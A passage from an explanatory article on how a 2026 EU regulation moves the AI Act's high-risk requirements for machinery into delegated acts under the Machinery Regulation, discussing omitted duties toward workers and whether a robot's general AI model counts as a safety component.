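The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, would have added its own requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. Lawmakers changed this in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The AI Act's technical requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by lawmakers. These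 must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents.

The argument for the change is that two overlapping laws would make manufacturers do the same work twice. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment for an AI safety component and another for the whole machine. A single law should also make it easier to assess a robot cell as a whole.

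EUROGIP is more cautious and thinks the outcome will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Until those acts apply, possibly for about 18 months, manufacturers have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general requirements but not the detailed ones for high-risk AI. Moving machinery to separate rules was not the only cause of this delay, because the same law gave makers of other AI-equipped products until August 2028 to comply.

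A better reason for concern is that the Commission does not have to carry over the AI Act's duties on organisations that use high-risk AI. The list of provisions that its delegated acts must reflect leaves them out. One of these duties requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before introducing such a system. Employers still have to assess risks and consult workers under ordinary health and safety law, but a worker might reasonably want to know that the new robot runs on a general model, and which instructions it will refuse.

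The new law also clarifies that AI counts as a *safety component* if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the law's introductory text, AI that only automates work or improves performance does not have a safety function. The maker of a humanoid could therefore argue that its general model only automates the work, and that a separate, certified filter keeps people safe.

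This argument is fairly strong for collisions, provided the filter stops the robot whenever the model gets something wrong. It is weak for the can of solvent, because the filter would allow the movement and the model's mistake alone could start the fire. If regulators accept the argument for every hazard because it holds for collisions, the part of the robot that decides where to put the can may not get the strictest checks.
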